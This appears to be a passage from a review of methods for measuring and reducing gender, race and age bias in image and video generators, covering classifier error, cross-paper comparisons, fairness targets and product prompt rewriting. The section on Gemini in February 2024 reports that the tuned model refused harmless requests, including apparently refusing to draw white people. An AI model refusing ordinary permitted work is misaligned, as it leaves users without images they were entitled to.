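Orgad and colleagues tested TIME with 24 generated images per prompt, and Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE with 250 per profession. If a generator draws women with probability $p$, the share of women among $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an even split, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 24 images and 3 points with 250.

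The classifier's mistakes add a second error. Suppose it labels a fraction $a$ of the women as women and a fraction $b$ of the men as men. If the true percentage of women is $F$, the classifier will on average report

$$F_{\text{seen}} = aF + (1-b)(100-F).$$

Sambandham and Schön tested three classifiers on portraits that FLUX generated from prompts stating gender and race. FairFace and CLIP labelled every gender correctly. The results for DeepFace imply that it recognised about 99% of one gender and 93% of the other, though they don't say which. In the table, women are assumed to be the group it recognised better.

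| True share of women | Usual range, 24 images | Usual range, 250 images | Average share reported by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0–13% | 2–6% | 11% |
| 50% | 29–71% | 44–56% | 53% |

The ranges cover about 95% of batches and assume perfect labels. More images would narrow the ranges but would not reduce the classifier's error. In this example, the classifier makes a very skewed generator look less skewed than it is (a Δ of 0.78 instead of 0.92), so it would also understate the benefit of a successful correction.

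Chance also raises Δ because the measure ignores direction, so an excess of women in one profession doesn't cancel an excess of men in another. A generator equally likely to depict a woman or a man would still average a Δ of 0.16 with 24 images per profession and 0.05 with 250. As a control, Orgad and colleagues wrote a randomly chosen gender into each prompt for the unedited model. This control scored 0.14, which is a fairer benchmark than zero for TIME's 0.28.

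When a classifier's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for $F$. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) proposes a statistical version of this correction, called CLEAM, which also gives a range for the true share. The correction works only if the error rates still hold for the images being scored, but debiased images may be harder to label.

### What the labels mean

A generated person has no gender identity or ancestry, so a label can only describe how the person looks. That is often enough for auditing stereotypes, which also depend on appearance, but someone has to decide which categories to use and where to draw the boundaries between them.

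Gandikota and colleagues gave no race scores for UCE because they considered classifying race from pictures problematic for both CLIP and people. In Sambandham and Schön's test, FairFace identified the intended race in 92.8% of portraits, DeepFace in 88.4% and CLIP in 84.8%. FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern people as Indian, so the researchers left those two groups out of their main experiment. The intended race came from the prompts, so even the 92.8% only measures how well FairFace's labels match the way FLUX depicts each group.

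Kupssinskü and colleagues compared human labels with those of GPT-4o. Two people labelled 1,200 SDXL images, half of them corrected with DeCoDi, the guidance method that made most of the nurses in its images male. Both people saw the images one at a time, in random order, without knowing which version of the model had made each one. The table shows how often each pair of raters chose the same label.

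| Images and attribute | Person 1 and person 2 | GPT-4o and person 1 | GPT-4o and person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, gender, before correction | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Nurses, gender, after | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Firefighters, race, before | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters, race, after | 74% | 63% | 59% |
| CEOs, age, before | 50% | 24% | 67% |
| CEOs, age, after | 83% | 80% | 95% |

The 99% agreement on uncorrected nurses is little evidence that people can label gender consistently. Since 99.5% of the labels were "female", two people labeling at random in that proportion would also agree 99% of the time. The 92% agreement after correction is better evidence, because the images were more varied.

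For gender and race, agreement fell after the correction. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that DeCoDi produced people with mixed characteristics. If so, a classifier that works well on a model's ordinary images may be less accurate on the corrected ones.

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o's evaluation did not differ significantly from a human one. That was true for gender, but GPT-4o differed significantly from both human raters on the race of the corrected firefighters and the age of the uncorrected CEOs. The test compares only total counts, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing totals is acceptable for estimating a model's overall skew, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o labels individual pictures as people do.

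### The same method in different papers

TIME's scores are hard to compare across papers. With all the professions edited in one model, TIME lowered Δ from 0.57 to 0.48 in Orgad and colleagues' test and from 0.67 to 0.44 in Gandikota and colleagues' test. The final scores look similar, but the reduction was 16% in the first test and 34% in the second.

The starting scores differ by about ten times the reported margins of error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in prompts or settings are more likely. The 0.48 may also be less reliable than it looks. All six shares that Orgad and colleagues list for the joint edit are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they used very few images. With 12 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would score 0.23 on average. They also used a single edit strength for all professions.

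The two papers therefore support the conclusion that TIME reduces gender skew, but much less in a jointly edited model than the 0.28 for separate edits suggests. They don't show which paper's measurement of the joint edit is more accurate.

UCE's results vary even more. The table gives Δ for gender from seven papers, with FD converted to Δ where necessary.

| Paper | Unedited | After UCE | Skew remaining |
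|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing* | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.26 | 38% |
| Park and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Mansi and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.58 | 73% |
| *EquiSteer* | 0.81 | 0.80 | 99% |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.76 | 85% |

Papers with greater initial skew almost always reported worse results for UCE. Perhaps some papers chose occupations or prompts with stronger stereotypes, which are harder to correct. Differences in how each team ran UCE probably matter too, and the UCE baseline in *EquiSteer* looks faulty. A rival method's lead over UCE in one paper is weak evidence of how the two would compare in another.

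### Reused numbers in the 2026 comparisons

Several recent papers follow the test that Shi and colleagues used for DiffLens, which scales bias features in h-space. Each method generates 500 images of nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The shared test makes the scores easier to compare, but many of them come from a single set of measurements.

In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi and colleagues introduced CO-ALIGN, which represents a model's associations as a graph, with concepts as points and their similarities as links. In the text encoder, similarity is the cosine between the concepts' average vectors. The U-Net has no single vector for each concept, so the researchers measure how strongly each cross-attention head affects a concept's CLIP score, then compare these effects across concepts.

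CO-ALIGN evens out the links from "nurse" to its two gendered versions by fine-tuning the text encoder and then the U-Net's cross-attention layers. A penalty keeps the gendered versions where they were. Fine-tuning takes about five minutes for the encoder and three hours for the U-Net on one A100 graphics card.

The table gives FD, where lower is better, and shows who measured each result.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Measured by |
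|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | Shi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning for balance | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | Shi and colleagues |
| Learned h-space vectors | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | Shi and colleagues |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | Shi and colleagues, its developers |
| UCE | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.207 | Mansi and colleagues |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | Zaleska and colleagues, its developers |
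| CO-ALIGN | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 | Mansi and colleagues, its developers |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | Its developers |

The last method, *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026), uses a small network, trained once for each generator, to predict from the U-Net's activations how an image-text encoder would represent the finished picture. An operator describes the groups in short sentences, and the method steers each image in a batch towards one of them. Its scores for gender and age were far worse than the best, but it needs no labelled images and no training for particular attributes.

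D'Audiffret and colleagues reran only the unedited model, obtained matching numbers, and took the other baselines from earlier papers. Zaleska and colleagues also took their competitors' results from an earlier paper, and Mansi and colleagues report the same FD scores for DiffLens and the learned vectors. The agreement between these papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

Mansi and colleagues report that CO-ALIGN improves on DiffLens by 30% for gender, but the difference in FD is only 0.014. With 500 images for each of four occupations, even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average FD of about 0.025, and a gap of 0.014 could easily arise by chance. CO-ALIGN's advantage for race is much too large to be due to chance.

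Image quality scores are hard to compare as well. D'Audiffret and colleagues also tested P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. Its FID without correction was 54.9 in the gender test, 62.8 in the race test and 73.9 in the eyeglasses test, because they compared its images with a different balanced set each time. A better FID can therefore come from better balance rather than sharper or more realistic pictures. CLIP score barely changes when edits are small and targeted.

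Results also depend on the strength of the correction, so a table with one row per method hides the trade-off between fairness and image quality. On P2, Debias Anything had an FD for race of 0.159 and an FID of 54.2 at a setting that favoured image quality. At a setting that favoured fairness, FD fell to 0.008 but FID worsened to 58.2.

Each of these comparisons also comes from a team testing its own method. A benchmark would be much better evidence if researchers with no competing method ran it, used the same prompts and classifier for every method, and tested each method at several strengths.

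### When text and image share the same layers

Most of these scores come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer, which has no separate cross-attention. Text tokens and image tokens enter the same attention calculation:

$$\begin{bmatrix}O_{\text{img}}\\O_{\text{txt}}\end{bmatrix}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{img}}\\Q_{\text{txt}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K_{\text{img}}\\K_{\text{txt}}\end{bmatrix}^{\top}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V_{\text{img}}\\V_{\text{txt}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

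In a U-Net, the vector for "CEO" enters every cross-attention layer unchanged, so TIME and UCE can calculate what a new matrix should do with it. In the joint transformers of newer generators, the developing picture also changes the text vectors, so after the first layer the vector for "CEO" differs between steps and random starts. Closed-form edits have erased concepts from FLUX, but that is weak evidence that they can balance who is shown in a profession.

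In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that most affect bias in these transformers. They ran the model on two prompts with the same random start, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how far the first image shifted towards the second. A few layers had most of the influence. Early ones set up the structure of the image, middle ones took stereotyped concepts from the text, and late ones spread those concepts across the image.

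FairFlow learns steering directions for these layers and adds them during a limited part of generation. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced gender and racial bias in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 with almost no extra computation. This suggests steering hidden layers can still work without h-space, although researchers have to find the right layers again for each architecture.

*RespoDiff* (2025) normally applies its modules to the U-Net's narrowest layer, but for Flux-mini, a smaller relative of FLUX, it applies them to the text representations instead. The paper reports a substantial reduction in gender bias on Flux-mini, though this change means the method tested there is only partly the same as the original.

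### Older methods on newer models

EquiSteer worked well on SDXL, which is an easier test of transfer because it still has a U-Net with cross-attention. Gaintseva and colleagues also found that CASteer's directions transfer between closely related models. They computed directions from a single step of SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, and used them at every step of ordinary SDXL.

Sambandham and Schön adapted two older methods, Debias-VL and Concept Algebra, to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On FLUX, Concept Algebra raised gender entropy from 0.08 to 0.91 for mechanics and from 0 to 0.66 for nurses, but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.24 for flight attendants. That drop could be chance, since it amounts to about four people in 100 images.

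On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the older method, Concept Algebra, brought all four professions to scores between 0.65 and 0.73, or roughly an 80/20 split, but the score for whether nurses still looked like nurses fell from 0.62 to 0.48. The method therefore transferred only partly. Embedding Arithmetic, the researchers' own method, did better in most of these tests.

### Autoregressive models and closed services

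An autoregressive image model builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. It has no noise prediction to correct or denoising steps to choose between. Developers could still steer its hidden layers or shift its next-token probabilities, but an early token might determine a person's gender for the rest of the sequence. The results above come from diffusion and flow-matching models, so they don't show how well these corrections would work on autoregressive ones.

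*Strike a POSE* (2026) notes that methods such as FairFlow, EquiSteer and DiffLens need access to a model's hidden layers or attention. The company that runs a closed service can use these methods, but its customers can only rewrite prompts, choose among several images or edit the result.

Closed services are also harder to audit. A company may rewrite prompts before they reach the model, so an outside test measures the whole service and can't separate the model's bias from the company's corrections. The company can also change the model or the corrections without notice, which would make earlier scores out of date.

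### From pictures to video

*FAIRT2V* extends the correction of text embeddings to Open-Sora, a video generator. For each prompt, it encodes a male and a female version and places the corrected embedding on the arc between them. If the original embedding is closer to the male version, the method deliberately places the corrected one closer to the female version to counteract the encoder's bias. For example, if the original is 20° from the male version and 30° from the female one, the corrected embedding lies 40% of the way from female to male.

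Using the corrected embedding throughout can make a person's appearance flicker or change between frames, so the method returns to the original embedding partway through. If $v$ is the original embedding, $v_{\text{fair}}$ the corrected one and $T$ the number of denoising steps, it switches back after

$$\hat T = \frac{T}{1+e^{-(1-\cos(v,v_{\text{fair}}))}}$$

steps. The paper describes this as correcting only the early steps, but the cosine can't exceed 1, so the correction always lasts for at least half of them.

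Labelling is harder in video because people enter and leave the frame. The researchers used Gemini to label whole videos and asked people to check the labels. They report a substantial reduction in gender bias with little loss of quality.

Their explanation of the bias is less certain. They generated 100 videos each of CEOs, doctors, nurses and teachers, and found that the gender balance closely followed the text encoder's associations. They conclude that the encoder is the main source of bias, but a match across four occupations doesn't rule out that the video network learned the same stereotypes from its own training data.

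## What mix of people should an image generator aim for?

Every balancing method needs a target, and most of the tests above used an even split between women and men. The choice matters for doctors, because an even split would exceed women's real share of the profession in the United States. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which women appeared in 7% of Stable Diffusion's images of doctors but made up 39% of doctors there.

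| Target | Women in 100 images of doctors |
|---|---|
| No correction | 7 |
| Share in the occupation (United States) | 39 |
| Share in the population | About 50 |
| Equal shares | 50 |
| Chosen by the user | Any number |

The 39% figure is a few years old and applies to one country. A generator that matched it exactly would have a Δ of 0.22 against an even split, the same as UCE's average in its developers' own test. Its images could therefore count as a perfect result if the target is 39%, or as an incomplete correction if the target is an even split.

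### Five possible targets

Aiming for **equal shares** of each group requires no statistics and doesn't carry past discrimination into the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues used this target to evaluate Fair Diffusion. They add that pictures of women and men in jobs where they are rare may encourage young people to follow their interests.

Their formal definition of fairness is statistical parity. If $y=1$ means that an image shows a firefighter and $a$ is the person's gender, it comes down to

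$$P(y=1\mid a=1)=P(y=1\mid a=0).$$

This makes gender and occupation independent, but it doesn't guarantee an even split. If 60% of the people in a collection of images are men, 60% of its firefighters must be men too. Friedrich and colleagues get an even split by also giving each gender the same probability.

With more than two groups, an equal split depends on how the groups are defined. The FairFace classifier uses seven racial groups, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. An equal split across all seven gives these three a combined 43% of the images. If they were merged into one group, leaving five in total, their share would be 20%.

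**Population shares** avoid this problem, because a larger group gets a larger share however finely the list divides it. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique meant to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately when a prompt, such as "firefighter", doesn't specify race or gender. Users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, though this doesn't show how closely the mix matched the world's population.

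The main objection is that a worldwide mix may not look like any particular country, as OpenAI conceded in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI's eventual goal, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), is instead to adapt the people in the images to the user's location. But that could still give the wrong mix, since a user in Norway may be making a poster for Kenya.

**Occupation shares** have the advantage of accuracy, since a picture of a hospital's staff would resemble a real hospital's staff. Friedrich and colleagues mention the job statistics of the user's country as one possible target. However, those statistics partly reflect who was kept out of a profession, and pictures that match them help make the resulting mix look normal. Many prompts also have no matching job statistics. One is "a successful person", for which Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found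 too little diversity in 20 DALL·E images.

If **the user chooses the distribution**, researchers don't have to. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, define fairness as matching a target the user sets. As a demonstration, they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. Fair Diffusion and FairT2I also accept a chosen target. Kang and colleagues treat the definition of a fair distribution as outside the scope of their work because it may depend on the use.

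Friedrich and colleagues recommend no particular mix, because they want to give users back some control from the few organisations that can afford to train large models. They also think that a society might want to over-represent a group for a while, for example in advertisements, to draw attention to discrimination, or to change the proportions gradually so that people get used to them.

The same control would let someone make a bias worse, as they acknowledge. The generator also still needs a default, because many users will never set a target.

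**No correction** avoids the side effects of the other options, and anyone who wants a picture of a female doctor can ask for one. But uncorrected output shows a far smaller share of female doctors than there is in reality, and it also depends on developers' earlier decisions, so it isn't a neutral record of the world. For example, when OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL·E 3, it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images. This reduced the model's bias against drawing women, because the filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

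For a prompt such as "a doctor" that gives no other details, there is a fairly strong case for showing men and women about equally often. An equal split nearly matches the population, and either a man or a woman is believable as a doctor. For race, the possible targets differ widely, and a developer who picks one has to defend the choice of both the population and the list of groups. For some prompts, though, varying the people at all would be wrong.

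### When history settles the question

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how an instruction to diversify people affects images of historical subjects. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 groups of people who took part in real events, 600 for testing race and 156 for gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, and a search program collected passages about them from Wikipedia. GPT-4o then used the passages to label which races or genders were involved and which was dominant. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

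The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for images of each group, with and without one of two diversity instructions. In one, they asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups. In the other, they stated that anyone could hold the role, whatever their race or gender. They used FairFace to label the faces.

Two of the measures work as follows. Suppose everyone at an event was white, and the image shows white people and members of three other groups. Of FairFace's seven groups, the image correctly includes one and correctly leaves out three, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. It shows three groups too many, an excess of 3/7, or 43%. The table gives DALL·E 3's averages for race.

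| Prompt | Accuracy | Excess of groups |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| "Diverse groups" instruction | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| "Anyone can hold the role" instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| "Diverse groups", with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| "Anyone can hold the role", with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% |

DALL·E 3 got about 35% of the groups wrong without the instructions, and the instructions raised that by about 8 percentage points. Some of the original error may come from FairFace, because mislabelling one face in a crowd can wrongly add a group. In Stable Diffusion, the instructions lowered accuracy for race by 3 to 5 points.

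Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the excess in diversity by 182% on average. The increase was 57% for race and 307% for gender, where the excess was only 5.2% to begin with. One row of the gender results is identical for both generators on all four of the study's measures, which suggests a copying error.

Their remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, uses a language model to add historical facts to the prompt before it goes to the generator. In one version the language model generates the facts itself, and in the other, shown in the table, it takes them from Wikipedia. Asking the language model to "think step by step" was less reliable, because the model could correctly state that only men had taken part in an event and still plan to include people of other genders.

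Adding retrieved facts raised accuracy for race above its level without any diversity instruction. However, the test favours this version, because it searches Wikipedia the same way the researchers did to write the answer key. Wan and colleagues also conclude that adding facts preserves diversity, but their benchmark contains only historical subjects, so it doesn't show whether the facts would make pictures of present-day doctors less varied.

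Later results suggest that developers can improve accuracy and diversity together. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on prompts with one expected answer, such as "the founding fathers". The images matched the expectation 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. Its images also showed a wider range of people when the prompt did not specify who should appear. However, OpenAI ran the test itself and did not state how many prompts it used. The 97% score also leaves little room to measure further progress.

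### Gemini in February 2024

Google ran into the same conflict at the start of February 2024, when it added image generation to its Gemini app using its Imagen 2 model. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), users objected to pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

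Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and that the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

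According to Raghavan, someone who asks for football players may want a variety of people, while someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. This rule determines when to diversify the people shown, but not what the mix should be.

Google announced changes to its procedures but said little about the mechanism. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers using English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, attempts by testers to provoke failures, and "clear product principles", but doesn't describe them further. Raghavan also didn't say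 whether the original "tuning" had changed the model, the prompts or both.

### How products rewrite prompts

Early testers of DALL·E 3 mostly got images of people who were white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing its instructions to ChatGPT, which turns a user's request into a more detailed prompt for the generator. If the request doesn't describe the people, ChatGPT adds descriptions of them. For example, "A portrait of a veterinarian" might become a prompt that states the veterinarian's gender and ethnicity.

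On OpenAI's internal scale, which is meaningful only for comparing set-ups, the original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. When a second language model revised the prompt again, the score rose to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, partly because the extra step would have made users wait longer.

Rewriting caused errors of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. A description of one person could also affect another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist next to him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity.

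Unlike editing weights or steering activations, this intervention changes the prompt before the text encoder receives it, so people can read and check the result. A language model can also recognise that a prompt is about the founding fathers, whereas a weight edit that balances "soldier" affects the word in every prompt, including one about a particular army in 1943. Because of these differences, the DoFaiR results on prompt instructions don't show how often the other methods would make the same mistakes.

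### What providers disclose

Developers can see some of this rewriting. OpenAI states in the current documentation for its image tool that the main language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", and that the revised text comes back with the image. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a similar process for DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service, where customers can read the revised prompt but can't turn the rewriting off.

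Figures on who appears in the images are harder to find. OpenAI published some for GPT-4o in March 2025, based on images generated from prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor".

| Images of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |

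The last row shows that for 54% of the prompts, all 20 images still showed the same gender. Even a generator that drew a woman only 7% of the time would produce such single-gender sets for only about 23% of prompts. The racial mix became broader overall, but the share of East Asian people fell.

OpenAI wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance. Yet it measured progress by entropy, which is highest when all groups are equally common, and said it would work to increase entropy. This measure made equal shares the implicit target, much as in research papers that report Δ against an even split.

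Two more recent documents, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its successor, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, report how well the safety systems block prohibited images. The later one breaks the results down by category, including sexual content, hate and violence. Neither gives figures for gender, race or skin tone, so outsiders can't tell from them what mix OpenAI now aims for or how close it comes.

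### The categories behind the target

A target also needs a list of groups, and the lists in use are crude. OpenAI counted two genders and seven racial groups. Friedrich and colleagues state that gender is not binary, but they counted only women and men because automatic classifiers recognize only two genders and Stable Diffusion responds poorly to non-binary instructions.

A better classifier would not fully solve this. Non-binary people have no common appearance, so a program could count them in pictures only if the pictures contained some visible sign, such as a particular haircut. A method that aimed for a fixed share of non-binary people would then learn to draw that sign, creating a stereotype. OpenAI noticed a similar problem in DALL·E 3, which had learned to strongly associate blindness and deafness with certain objects that may not represent blind or deaf people well.

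Racial categories carry the same risk. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that common definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people, and so are hard to apply to synthetic people. A picture counts as "Indian" if the classifier labels it "Indian", so a correction tuned to that count favours the faces the classifier recognises most easily. People of mixed ancestry, or whose appearance is less typical of their group, could become rarer in the images even as the scores improve.

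Developers could check for this by asking members of a group whether a set of images shows a believable range of people like them. That would be slower than running a classifier, but it wouldn't reward a generator for drawing the same recognisable face every time.
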